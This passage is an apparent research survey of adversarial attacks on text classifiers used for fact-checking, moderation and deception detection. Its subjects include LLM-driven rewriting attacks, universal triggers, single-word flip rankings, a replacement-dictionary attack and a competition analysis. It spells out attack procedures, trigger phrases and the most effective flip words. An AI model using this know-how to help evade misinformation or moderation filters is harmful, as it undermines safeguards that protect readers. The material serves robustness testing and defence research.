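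Instructions that moved a text away from its usual style worked best. Informal rewording was most effective on news and Wikipedia-based claims, and formal rewording on Twitter threads. The gains over plain rephrasing were modest. On partisan news, for example, the informal style raised the average BODEGA score from 0.14 to 0.18. Informal rewordings stayed about as close to the original meaning as plain ones, so the extra successes did not come from looser paraphrasing. The classifiers may have learnt to treat a text's formality as evidence about its credibility.

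### What the annotators preferred

Two linguists compared 350 pairs of adversarial examples without knowing which attack had produced each example. Each pair contained one example from TREPAT and one from the best rival attack for that victim and task. The table shows how often the linguists chose TREPAT's example when they made a clear choice.

| Task | Better at keeping the meaning | More natural language |
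|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 75.0% | 59.4% |
| Propaganda | 63.6% | 52.5% |
| Fact-checking | 65.8% | 40.5% |
| Rumours | 69.4% | 51.5% |

When both linguists judged the same pair and made a clear choice, they agreed 75% of the time on meaning and 63% on naturalness. Two people choosing at random would agree about half the time, so the naturalness results are weak evidence. The preference on meaning is more convincing, but the linguists only said which version was better, so both could have been bad. For partisan news, the comparison was only with the random-word version of BERT-ATTACK, because the other competing methods had no successes there.

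The printed examples show why TREPAT tends to preserve meaning better. In a sentence about the *Guardian* newspaper, BERT-ATTACK changed the newspaper's name to "forward", while TREPAT changed "verified facts" to "confirmed data". In another, about the eight legs of Sleipnir, a horse in Norse mythology, BERT-ATTACK changed the number to six, while TREPAT produced "eight hooves!", which is odd but keeps the number right.

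TREPAT's typical fault is repetition, such as "american 1986 american movie". The fault is more serious in one fact-checking example, where the claim was that Colin Kaepernick starts for the San Francisco 49ers and the evidence said that the team had selected him in the 2011 draft. TREPAT repeated the mention of the draft and dropped the team's name. Przybyła and colleagues list this as unnatural repetition, but the rewrite also removes relevant evidence, so a classifier might be right to change its answer.

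The TREPAT paper acknowledges several limits. Its experiments used BeamAttack with reduced settings, not a version redesigned for small budgets, so BeamAttack could probably do better. Language models also tend to replace crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms, which sound out of place in the angry posts that a moderation filter has to judge. TREPAT's filter removes most of these euphemisms, leaving fewer changes to try.

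TREPAT's most important limit is that its beam search needs a numerical score from the victim classifier. Whole rephrasings should depend less on scores, since each one is a complete attempt, but Przybyła and colleagues did not test them without scores.

### Fact-checkers that answer only true or false

*CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that needs no score. It targets systems that search for evidence about a claim and then compare the two. A rewrite can mislead such a system by making it retrieve the wrong evidence or misjudge the right evidence.

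The attack uses two copies of GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. One rewrites the claim. If the rewrite fails, the other uses the failed attempts to revise the instructions for the next one. An attempt succeeds only if it changes the verdict and passes four automatic checks: two similarity scores and two judgements by a language model, one on meaning and one on readability. The attack is limited to 10 queries per claim.

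Bethany and colleagues tested four systems on 500 political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Verifact and ICL are their versions of academic designs, which combine a language model with Google searches. ClaimBuster is an early automated fact-checker, and Perplexity is a commercial service that searches the web. The success rates in the table cover only claims that each system had judged correctly.

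| System | Accuracy before attack | Best older attack | CAMOUFLAGE | CAMOUFLAGE after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 71.2% | 3.9% | 30.4% | 10.6% |
| Verifact | 82.4% | 2.2% | 40.3% | 20.8% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.0% | 26.6% | 97.0% | 58.3% |
| Perplexity | 86.2% | 1.2% | 20.0% | 10.4% |

The average success rate is 46.9%, but it falls to 30.2% without ClaimBuster. ClaimBuster often returned a result of too little information to classify a rewritten claim, and the test counted this as an error. Many of its errors were therefore missing verdicts, which are less harmful than labeling a false claim true.

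The comparison with older attacks is also uneven, as Bethany and colleagues acknowledge. TextFooler and the others need scores, so they were run on a surrogate model and their success depended on the results carrying over to the real target, while CAMOUFLAGE got feedback from the target itself. Revising the instructions helped, but less than using a language model as the attacker. With fixed instructions, the attack still succeeded 35.9% of the time against Verifact and 14.6% against Perplexity.

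The successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals and much harder to read. They also contained more hedging words, such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially", which raise doubt about the rewrites' validity because a hedge can make a false claim defensible. For example, "The senator reportedly took the money" can be true even if the senator did not take it. Three annotators helped set the similarity thresholds, and on their 200 examples the combined checks accepted no rewrite that the annotators had rejected. But Bethany and colleagues chose the thresholds on those same examples, so this result does not show how well the checks work on new ones.

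When another language model simplified the successful rewrites before the system judged them, success rates fell by 40% to 65% (last column of the table). The simplifier had instructions to remove ambiguous qualifiers, so part of this drop may come from restoring the original claim. The attack also had no chance to adapt to the simplifier.

### Successes that change the claim

*AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often rewriting succeeds by changing the claim. GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Mistral-7B rewrote 400 false claims in five ways, with one attempt each and no feedback from the victim classifier. A program then broke each claim into its subject, relation, object and essential details, such as dates, and checked whether each part still followed from the rewrite. One claim dated the film *Reign Over Me* to 2010, but the evidence said 2007. Mistral's rewrite gave the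 year as 2007, and it fooled the classifier only in that the classifier no longer rejected the claim.

| Rewriter and method | Victim | Success rate | Successes that keep the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, removing details | Gemma-7B | 78.4% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1, removing details | Gemma-7B | 41.1% | 2.1% |
| Mistral-7B, complex rewriting | BERT | 90.0% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, complex rewriting | BERT | 57.1% | 51.7% |

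The 0.3% in the top row is a single claim out of 375. An ordinary similarity filter would not have exposed the problem, since it lowered GPT-4.1's rate only from 41.1% to 40.3%. In the last two rows, GPT-4.1 produced more than three times as many valid examples as Mistral, although Mistral had the higher raw success rate.

The program's verdicts matched those of human experts on 87.5% of 400 test pairs, and it was more likely to accept a bad rewrite than to reject a good one. Cen and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 repair 40 invalid successes so that they made the original false claim again, and only nine still fooled the victim. These tests did not include CAMOUFLAGE, but they suggest that its success rates could fall under a stricter check.

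### Making invented stories sound true

Some classifiers try to detect lying from the wording of a statement alone. Changing a detail in a made-up story matters less here, because the story is still made up. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) used 243 accounts of real events and 262 invented ones. Language models rewrote the invented accounts to sound true, and both people and classifiers judged the results.

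In an initial study of 981 people, those who judged truthfulness directly did no better than guessing, even on the original stories. Those who rated only how detailed each story was did slightly better, because true accounts tend to contain more detail. Rewriting the invented stories removed this advantage. A fine-tuned language model was still 71% accurate at worst, down from 78%, and a simple classifier based on word counts stayed at about 64%.

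The follow-up study compared rewrites aimed at people with rewrites aimed at the word-count classifier. For rewrites aimed at people, GPT-4o was told that readers would look for detail. For those aimed at the classifier, it was given the classifier's ten most important word stems and its score for the story. People again rated the stories for detail. The table reports the probability that a randomly chosen true story gets a higher truthfulness rating than a randomly chosen invented one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

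| Invented stories | People | Word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Rewritten to fool people | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Rewritten to fool the classifier | 0.61 | 0.48 |

Each kind of rewrite fooled only its intended target, either the classifier or people. This gives some support to using human reviewers alongside a classifier, although people were poor judges even at their best. An attacker might try to fool both with one rewrite, which the study did not test.

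Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether the rewrites kept the meaning by asking 244 other people whether each story followed realistically from a short summary of the event. The rewrites did as well as the originals. People cannot spot every invented detail from a summary of two or three sentences, but such details do not change the correct label of a story that was false from the start.

In October 2026, members of the same group published *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026), which compared attacks by people with attacks by a language model. The target was ModernBERT, an updated version of BERT. Each attacker had up to ten attempts per story and saw the classifier's label and confidence after every attempt. ModernBERT had classified all the original stories correctly with at least 80%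 confidence.

| Goal | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Make an invented story pass as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a true story look invented | 52.2% | 4.2% |

Llama's rewrites moved towards wording that the classifier labelled truthful, whichever goal Llama was given. They contained more sensory detail, fewer words about thinking and more complex sentences. People, however, adjusted their wording to the goal. The success rates for people exclude 70 rewrites, about a quarter of the total, that strayed furthest from the original events. None of Llama's rewrites needed to be removed.

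Pfründer and colleagues also had Llama paraphrase the stories without mentioning deception. A single plain paraphrase made 35.4% of the invented stories pass as true, compared with 53.8% for a first attempt at deception. The classifier would therefore miss many invented stories whose writers had only used a language model to tidy their prose. The experiment covered only one classifier, and it used stories that the classifier had labelled with high confidence, so any change would have moved some of them closer to the threshold.

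Everyday rewriting seems to do less harm when a classifier has evidence to check. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) reports tests of current claim-checking models, using prompts that imitate ordinary requests to reword a text. With Google's Gemma 4 31B, five kinds of rewriting lowered the F-score from 0.82 to between 0.80 and 0.81. These rewrites were not designed to fool the model, so the results do not show how well it would withstand an attack like CAMOUFLAGE.

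## Ranking the single words that flip a classifier

Most attacks start a new search for each text, even though the same words often work again. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu et al., *Expert Systems*, July 2025) builds a test around this repetition. Xu and colleagues had examined adversarial examples from existing attacks on BERT. On short film reviews, TextFooler had changed only one word in 49% of its examples, and BAE and CLARE had done so in about two-thirds of theirs. Some words also recurred. Inserting "online", for example, repeatedly made BERT label business stories as technology news.

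A tester can therefore start from the words instead of the texts. For each word in the classifier's vocabulary, the tester counts how many texts would get a different label if that word replaced one of the words in them. These counts can reveal what the classifier has wrongly learnt.

### Universal triggers

An earlier step in this direction came from Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. A universal trigger is a short string of words that pushes a model towards a chosen answer when an attacker adds it to any text. If $t$ is a text, $\tilde{y}$ the label the attacker wants and $L$ the model's error measured against that label, the search looks for the trigger $t_{\text{adv}}$ that gives

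$$\min_{t_{\text{adv}}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(\tilde{y}, f(t_{\text{adv}}; t))\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over all texts in the dataset. The search begins with a placeholder such as "the the the" in front of a batch of positive reviews. It uses HotFlip's gradient estimate, averaged over the batch, to find better words for each position, then repeats the process with another batch.

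The search produced the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" against a BiLSTM. Adding these three words to positive film-review sentences cut the classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The search could not use words that express an opinion, such as "awful". A one-word trigger cut accuracy to 46%, and a ten-word trigger to 13%.

Wallace and colleagues also attacked models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When they put "nobody" in front of the second sentence, one model labeled 99.43% of the pairs whose second sentence follows from the first as contradictions. The word worked just as well on a model that the search had not used, reducing its accuracy on these pairs from 90.88% to 0.50%.

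Much of this comes from the training data. "Nobody" had the strongest statistical association with the contradiction label of any word in the second sentences. Other strongly associated words, including "no" and "tv", also cut accuracy to below 4% without any search. The model had learnt to rely on single words instead of comparing the two sentences. However, "nobody" can also suggest a real negation, so some altered pairs may not have a clear correct label.

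*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that a filter can easily spot nonsense triggers like "zoning tapping fiennes", but *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had already presented triggers that look natural to people. The weakness persists. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) found short endings that changed a current commercial model's answers on 43% of new documents.

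A trigger search finds a few strong phrases. It does not measure how much influence each of the other words in the vocabulary has.

### Flip capability and robustness

Xu and colleagues measure this with two numbers, κ for a word and ρ for a classifier. Let $D^+$ be the set of sentences that the classifier labels correctly and $V$ its vocabulary. For each sentence $x_i$ and word $w_j$, the tester replaces each word, one at a time, with $w_j$. $A_{ij}$ is 1 if the classifier gives at least one of these versions a different label, and 0 otherwise.

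The flip capability of a word is the share of sentences that it can flip:

$$\kappa(w_j) = \frac{1}{|D^+|} \sum_i A_{ij}$$

The single-word robustness of the classifier is the share of all sentence and word pairs that produce no flip:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|D^+|\,|V|} \sum_{i,j} (1 - A_{ij})$$

There are $|D^+|\,|V|$ pairs, so adding up the ones in this formula and dividing by the number of pairs gives 1. What remains is

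$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_j \left( \frac{1}{|D^+|} \sum_i A_{ij} \right) = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_j \kappa(w_j)$$

The robustness of the classifier is therefore one minus the average flip capability of its words. The last line of the paper's pseudocode omits the division by $|V|$, which an implementation needs to compute this average.

### A case with four sentences and five words

Suppose a classifier correctly labels four headlines as business news, and a tester tries five words on each. To test "Linux" on "Oil prices fell on Monday", the tester replaces each of the headline's five words in turn, submitting "Linux prices fell on Monday", then "Oil Linux fell on Monday", and so on. In the invented results below, 1 means that the word changes the label in at least one position.

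| Headline | Linux | goal | minister | cloud | piano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil prices fell on Monday | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bank cuts its lending rate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline shares rise again | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carmaker reports record profit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **κ** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the 20 pairs flip, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1+0+0+0+0}{5} = 0.8$$

The same four flips could fall elsewhere in the table without changing ρ.

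| Where the flips are | κ of the five words | ρ | Headlines that one word can flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word flips all four headlines | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 4 of 4 |
| Four words each flip a different headline | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 0.8 | 4 of 4 |
| Four words all flip the same headline | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 0.8 | 1 of 4 |

These classifiers have different problems. In the first case, an attacker who knows about "Linux" can flip any headline without further search, but the developer has only one word to investigate. In the second, the attacker has to find the right word for each headline. In the third, none of the five words can flip three of the four headlines. A report that gives ρ should therefore also give the highest κ values and the share of texts that at least one word can flip.

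### Finding the flips without trying everything

Trying every word in every position is slow. On one Nvidia V100 GPU, it took 12 minutes per news item from AG News and about 7 minutes per film review from MR. The whole calculation for BERT took 197 GPU hours on AG News and 115 on MR, enough for about 1,000 texts from each at those speeds.

Xu and colleagues therefore developed a shortcut called EUBA, the efficient upper bound algorithm. It hides one word of the sentence at a time and calculates the gradient at the hidden position. If $s_k$ is the sentence with word $k$ hidden, and $e_w$ and $e_{\text{mask}}$ are the vectors of a new word and of the hidden-word symbol, then the estimate for putting $w$ in position $k$ is

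$$u_w^{(k)} = \log f(y \mid s_k) + (e_w - e_{\text{mask}}) \cdot \nabla \log f(y \mid s_k)$$

Here $f(y \mid s_k)$ is the probability of the correct label, so a low $u$ suggests the word is likely to flip the sentence. A 43-word news item needs only 43 gradient calculations, one per position, to estimate the effect of all of the roughly 1.3 million possible replacements.

The estimates are rough, so EUBA checks the promising replacements on the classifier itself, in two rounds:

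1. It tests replacements in order, starting with the lowest $u$, and stops after a set number of failures in a row (512 by default).
2. It then tests the words that have flipped the most other sentences with the same label. It tries each word only in its most promising position and again stops after 512 failures in a row.

The second round can find words that the gradient ranks too low. EUBA confirms every flip it counts but can miss some, so its κ values are lower bounds and its ρ is an upper bound.

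For BERT on AG News, EUBA gave a ρ of 91.5%, while brute force gave 90.9%. On MR, the figures were 86.4% and 83.8%. Average κ is one minus ρ, so EUBA found about 93% of the flips on AG News (8.5 out of 9.1 percentage points) and about 84% on MR (13.6 out of 16.2). That is good enough to rank words, but the missed flips make a classifier look slightly more robust than it is.

### What the audit found in BERT

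A ρ of 90.9% sounds high, but BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries. The remaining 9.1% amounts to

$$0.091 \times 30{,}000 \approx 2{,}700$$

label-flipping words for an average news item. For a film review, the figure is about 4,900. Xu and colleagues leave out punctuation and word fragments, which reduces the vocabulary to about 20,000 words and these figures to about 1,800 and 3,200. By either count, an attacker has plenty of words to choose from.

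Almost any word in the vocabulary, however unrelated to the subject, could also change the label of some texts if put in the right place. On AG News, 95% of words could each flip at least 6.5% of the items, and on MR, 95% could each flip at least 12.4% of the reviews.

These figures come from the texts used to train the classifier. For film reviews, EUBA's estimate of ρ fell from 86.4% on the training texts to 77.2% on new ones, though for news it fell only from 91.5% to 90.1%. New texts better show how a classifier will behave in use, so a developer should measure ρ on them as well.

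The strongest words depended on the task. On AG News, seven of the top ten related to technology, and "Linux" alone could flip 49% of the items. Nouns made up 899 of the top 1,000. On MR, most of the top ten were negative words such as "never", and verbs made up about a third of the top 1,000.

To find out whether BERT needed these words, Xu and colleagues removed each of the top ten from sentences that contained it. This hardly affected accuracy on AG News, and on MR accuracy stayed above 70% for eight of the ten words. BERT could usually classify a text without the word, yet adding it to other texts caused many errors. Mentioning Linux once in a sports report does not make the report technology news, so BERT had probably learnt a superficial link between the word and the label. A developer who sees this in an audit can look for the link in the training data.

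### Does a tiny group of words cause half the errors?

In August 2025, MIT's news office reported in *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025) that 0.1% of the 30,000 words could account for almost half of all label reversals in some applications. The paper itself supports a different claim, that words in the top 0.1% can each flip up to 38.7% of the texts on AG News and 49.4% on MR.

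The first is a share of all flips and the second is a share of texts. They differ because thousands of other words can flip the same texts. In the MR results, the top 0.1% is 30 words. If each of them flips 49.4% of the reviews, their share of all flips is

$$\frac{30 \times 0.494}{30{,}000 \times 0.162} \approx 0.3\%$$

where 0.162 is the average κ. Even if all 30 words flipped every review, they would account for only about 0.6% of the flips. On AG News, the maximum would be about 1.1%.

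A defence that dealt with 30 words would deprive attackers of the words that are easiest to reuse, but more than 99% of the possible flips on MR would remain. Chandler's version wrongly suggests that such a defence would remove nearly half of the weakness.

The paper's phrase "as much as" is also a little unclear. It suggests that 38.7% is the highest κ on AG News, but "Linux" has a κ of 49%. The two percentages are more likely the lowest κ in the top group.

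### SP-Attack

A word that can flip half of all texts makes an attack possible with little computation. SP-Attack can put each of the 50 words with the highest κ in any position of a text, which gives 43 × 50 = 2,150 versions of a 43-word news item. It tests these versions until it has found 50 that change the label or has tried them all.

It then picks the successful version with the highest score:

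$$3 \times \cos\big(H(x'), H(x)\big) - 20 \times \frac{\text{PPL}(x')}{\text{PPL}(x)}$$

$H$ is the sentence vector from the Universal Sentence Encoder, so the first part rewards similarity to the original. PPL is perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns the wording a lower probability. Awkward sentences usually have higher perplexity, so the second part penalises a loss of fluency.

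Suppose that one version has a similarity of 0.97 and raises the perplexity by 30%, while another has a similarity of 0.90 and raises it by 10%. The scores are

$$3 \times 0.97 - 20 \times 1.3 = -23.09 \qquad 3 \times 0.90 - 20 \times 1.1 = -19.30$$

and the attack picks the second version. With these weights, fluency nearly always decides. Going from no similarity to perfect similarity adds 3 points, which a 15% rise in perplexity cancels out. The main protection for meaning is a separate rule, under which an attack counts as successful only if the similarity is above 0.8.

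The table gives success rates against BERT. The "one word" columns count only examples in which the attack changed a single word.

| Attack | AG News, any number of words | AG News, one word | MR, any number of words | MR, one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 11.1% | 72.4% | 35.6% |
| BAE | 19.3% | 6.9% | 41.3% | 27.5% |
| CLARE | 84.4% | 32.6% | 90.0% | 59.6% |
| SP-Attack | 82.7% | 82.7% | 93.5% | 93.5% |

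SP-Attack did about as well with one word as CLARE did with several, but the comparison favours SP-Attack in two ways. It uses a word ranking that requires the classifier's gradients, while the other three attacks use only the classifier's output. Also, the one-word rates for those three count cases where one word happened to be enough, and a search designed to find such cases would probably find more.

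Classifiers with similar ρ can have different success rates. DistilBERT had almost the same ρ as BERT on film reviews (85.6% against 86.4%), but SP-Attack succeeded on only 73.2% of DistilBERT's reviews. This can happen because ρ covers the whole vocabulary, while SP-Attack uses only 50 words and rejects versions that are too unlike the original.

Once the ranking exists, SP-Attack uses an average of 470 queries per film review, compared with 1,460 for CLARE. Computing κ takes another 12,242 queries for each review in the ranking sample. With a sample of 1,000, an attacker would have to attack about 12,000 reviews before SP-Attack used fewer queries overall. This hardly matters to a developer who can query the classifier freely. For a social media user limited to 50 posts a day, even 470 queries is too many, but SP-Attack uses much of that total to collect up to 50 successful versions to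 choose from, so someone who stopped at the first success would need far fewer.

### What people made of the examples

Putting "Linux" or "never" into a sentence could easily change its meaning or make it less fluent, so Xu and colleagues asked paid workers in the United States to judge 100 examples from each dataset. Two workers rated each example from 1 to 5 for similarity to the original and for fluency. They also said whether the altered text still belonged to its original class.

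| Dataset | Attack | Similarity | Fluency | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 3.40 | 3.41 | 80% |
| AG News | CLARE | 3.37 | 3.33 | 82% |
| AG News | SP-Attack | 3.47 | 3.39 | 87% |
| MR | TextFooler | 3.93 | 3.47 | 69% |
| MR | CLARE | 3.96 | 3.41 | 83% |
| MR | SP-Attack | 4.02 | 3.48 | 93% |

SP-Attack was better at keeping the label, probably partly because the rest of the text stayed the same. The differences in similarity and fluency are too small to mean much, especially since the two workers gave exactly the same fluency rating only about 30% of the time. They agreed on the label about 80% of the time.

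If the label results held for every successful attack, SP-Attack's genuine success rate would be about 72% on AG News (82.7% × 87%) and 87% on MR. The true figures may be lower, because the workers saw only texts on which all three attacks had succeeded, and these may have been the easiest to alter without changing the class.

### What the ranking leaves out

SP-Attack filters its results for meaning and fluency, but κ and ρ count any change of label, even when the new label is correct. Replacing "good" with "bad" in "a good film" should change the label, and "Linux prices fell on Monday" might well belong under technology. A ρ of 100% is therefore not a sensible goal, because a classifier that reached it would keep the same label even when one word reversed the meaning of a review. Xu and colleagues did not measure what share of the flips behind κ were legitimate attacks. A high κ is a reason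 to check the word in context, and a fall in ρ after a change to the classifier is a reason to investigate.

The measures also cover only attacks that replace one word with another. They do not count insertions, misspellings or rewritten phrases, so a classifier with a high ρ may still be easy to fool in those ways. Each ranking applies to one classifier and one task, so a developer has to repeat the audit after retraining.

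EUBA needs gradients, so an outsider cannot run it directly on a platform's classifier. Xu and colleagues suggest that an insider could compute the ranking and leak the strongest words. Anyone with the list would then need only the ability to post.

Their tests covered BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. The journal version's subtitle and Chandler's article both refer to "LLMs", but the paper leaves larger language models to future work. It is unknown how far the paper's figures apply to a classifier like the 7-billion-parameter Gemma.

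### A dictionary of replacements

An attacker without access to gradients can rank replacements by recording which ones work. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) did this in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* for classifiers that label IMDB film reviews positive or negative. Their dictionary ranks pairs of words, such as "brilliant" and its replacement "brainy", while κ ranks a new word regardless of which word it replaces.

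To build the dictionary, they took the 200 most frequent words in the reviews, leaving out names and common words like "the". They ran a modified TextFooler on reviews containing each word and recorded the replacements that helped to change a label. Each replacement of $w$ by $w'$ then received a score:

$$\text{Score} = C + L + F - S$$

- $C$ is the fall in the classifier's probability for the correct label.
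- $L$ is the replacement's influence as estimated by LIME.
- $F$ is the share of all replacements of $w$ in which using $w'$ changed the label.
- $S$ is meant to penalise a change in meaning.

The paper calculates $S$ as the altered text's similarity to the original minus its similarity when $w'$ is changed back to $w$. If a replacement lowers similarity from 0.96 to 0.94, $S$ is −0.02, and subtracting it raises the score. The formula as printed therefore gives higher scores to replacements that change the meaning more, so anyone rebuilding the attack should check the sign.

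Positive and negative reviews have separate dictionaries because a replacement that works in one direction rarely works in the other. For example, changing "brilliant" to "brainy" can make a positive review look negative to the classifier, but the reverse change may have no effect on a negative review.

To attack a new review, the program submits it to the classifier to get its label and picks the matching dictionary. It then applies the highest-scoring replacements one after another until the label changes, up to a limit of 30. Finally, it undoes each replacement in turn and leaves out any that the attack did not need. Scores rise for replacements that keep working and fall for those that fail.

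These are the results against BERT. E2A is an earlier attack that learns which words matter from a separate set of texts.

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 99.58% | 787 | 4.2% |
| TextFooler | 99.01% | 107 | 14.1% |
| E2A | 99.36% | 39 | 4.1% |
| Dictionary, no practice attacks | 98.51% | 29.11 | 5.4% |
| Dictionary, after 2,000 practice attacks | 99.70% | 27.49 | 5.4% |
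| Dictionary from a similar model, after 2,000 practice attacks | 99.29% | 30.01 | 5.0% |

The attack changes 5.4% of the words, or about 12 in an IMDB review of average length (215 words), so it is not a single-word attack. It uses 27 queries, well within a budget of 50 even for a long review, because it does not have to rank the words of each new text.

The average leaves out the queries used in preparation. At about 29 queries each, 2,000 practice attacks take about 58,000 queries, or more than three years at 50 a day. Practice adds little, however, because the dictionary succeeded on 98.51% of reviews without it. An attacker could also build the dictionary on a surrogate model, which lowered the success rate only slightly. Even without practice, replacements collected from BERT fooled two smaller networks of different designs more than 96% of the time.

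The BERT victim model was trained on only 1,000 reviews, and a classifier with more training might be harder to fool. The 107 queries reported for TextFooler also looks low, since ranking every word of an average review would take about 215. The query counts may therefore not be comparable with those in other studies.

Enhos and colleagues asked five English teachers to label 100 altered texts. On average, the teachers gave 95.6 of them the original label. But they rated the texts' similarity to the originals at only 3.6 out of 5 and often described them as "clunky" or "unnatural". Practice attacks probably make this worse, because a replacement's score rises whenever it changes the label, even if it also changes the meaning. The average similarity, measured automatically, fell from 0.96 without practice to 0.94 with it.

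Awkward wording alone does not explain why the attack works. In a sample of 500 altered sentences, BERT classified many of the strangest correctly but misclassified several fluent ones. A filter that blocks odd-sounding text would therefore stop only some of these attacks.

The dictionary covers only English film reviews with two possible labels. Slang, emojis and creative spelling would make it less useful on social media, although an attacker could build a new dictionary from a platform's own posts.

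## Checking whether the altered text keeps its meaning

An attack program counts a success whenever the classifier's answer changes, even if the edit also changed the correct label. Przybyła and colleagues give an example in their instructions for judges in the InCrediblAE competition. The original claim says that Carol Danvers, a character in video games and television series, is a real person, and the altered version says she is fictional. A classifier should reject the first claim and accept the second.

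To interpret an attack's success rate, a tester needs to know how many of the altered texts are still valid. Human readers have to judge this, and the tester can ask them either whether the text still means the same or whether it still deserves the same label. The answers can differ. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* gives the example of a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. More often, a text keeps its correct label although some of its meaning has changed. The definition of an adversarial example depends only on the label, but many of the studies that dispute the value of attacks asked about meaning.

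### The InCrediblAE competition

InCrediblAE took place in 2024 as part of CLEF, a conference on evaluating language technology. Six teams attacked classifiers for BODEGA's four tasks and for tweets about COVID-19. Each task had a BiLSTM, a BERT and a RoBERTa to attack, and the organisers revealed the RoBERTa only a week before the submissions. To make the RoBERTa harder to fool, they first trained it on the ordinary data and ran BERT-ATTACK on the training texts. They then trained it again on the original texts together with the altered ones that had fooled it.

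The five attack sets contain 2,231 texts. Six teams altered each text for each of the three victim classifiers, and the organisers did the same with BERT-ATTACK and DeepWordBug for comparison, which produced 2,231 × 3 victims × 8 attackers = 53,544 modified texts.

The leaderboard averages the BODEGA score over the 15 combinations of task and victim classifier. The organisers also drew 100 successful examples at random from each team's fact-checking attack on RoBERTa, and judges marked whether each one kept the meaning, changed it or made no sense. The last column below is the product of the two before it, and estimates how often each attack changed the classifier's answer while keeping the meaning.

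| Team | Main method | Average BODEGA score | Answers changed (fact-checking, RoBERTa) | Meaning kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | Several word-replacing attacks | 0.75 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | BeamAttack | 0.71 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| TurQUaz | Homoglyphs and split words | 0.49 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | Words from a language model | 0.48 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | Homoglyphs and word replacement | 0.38 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
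| SINAI | Homoglyphs | 0.35 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The judges' ranking of how well the edits kept the meaning was almost the reverse of the leaderboard. SINAI, which had the lowest score, ranked first for keeping the meaning, although its edits fooled this RoBERTa only half the time. MMU_NLP and TurQUaz had the best combined figures, and the leaderboard's top two had the worst.

The BODEGA score includes a rating for meaning, but this rating did not match the judges' decisions. It averaged 0.84 for TextTrojaners and 0.78 for MMU_NLP, although the judges accepted 7% of TextTrojaners' examples and 96% of MMU_NLP's. Przybyła and colleagues found that OpenFact had often changed times and places. TextTrojaners chose replacements that fit the context, regardless of the original word, and sometimes deleted words. Changing a year or place name leaves the rest of the passage intact, so it barely affects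 a program's rating of overall similarity.

Two people judged each pair of texts, one from the competing teams and one from the organisers, and a third settled disagreements. The first two reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. This measure compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce:

$$\text{kappa} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If two judges would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.52 means they agreed on 76% of the pairs. Many individual verdicts are therefore uncertain, but that could hardly explain a gap as wide as the one between 11% and 96%.

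The low figures for the word-replacing teams may still understate how many of their adversarial examples are valid. The judges saw both versions with the differences highlighted, and they had instructions to count a changed name, year or place as a change of meaning. Changing 1990 to 1991 would therefore count, even though a false claim may remain false after the edit. The sample also covers only fact-checking, where almost every word matters. OpenFact's edits to long partisan articles may have scored much better. The figures for the homoglyph teams may be too high, because the judges did not rate appearance, and Przybyła and colleagues point out that readers may distrust a post with oddly shaped letters.

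### Why BODEGA's own check looked better

Przybyła and colleagues, who developed BODEGA, had earlier reached a far more favourable result by reading adversarial examples themselves. They took the 20 highest-scoring examples in each task from BERT-ATTACK's run against the BiLSTM and sorted them by the kind of change.

| Change | Hyperpartisan news | Propaganda | Fact-checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
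| Same meaning | 6 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Typo or punctuation | 0 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Grammar | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Small change of meaning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Larger change, but only in minor sentences | 13 | – | – | 2 |
| Large change of meaning | 1 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

They counted every row except the last as a success for the attack, or 66 of 80 (82.5%). The successes include replacing "homes" with "houses", "explain" with "explained", and a comma with a question mark. In one long news article, the attack changed the area the Syrian army recaptured from "east Aleppo" to "south Aleppo".

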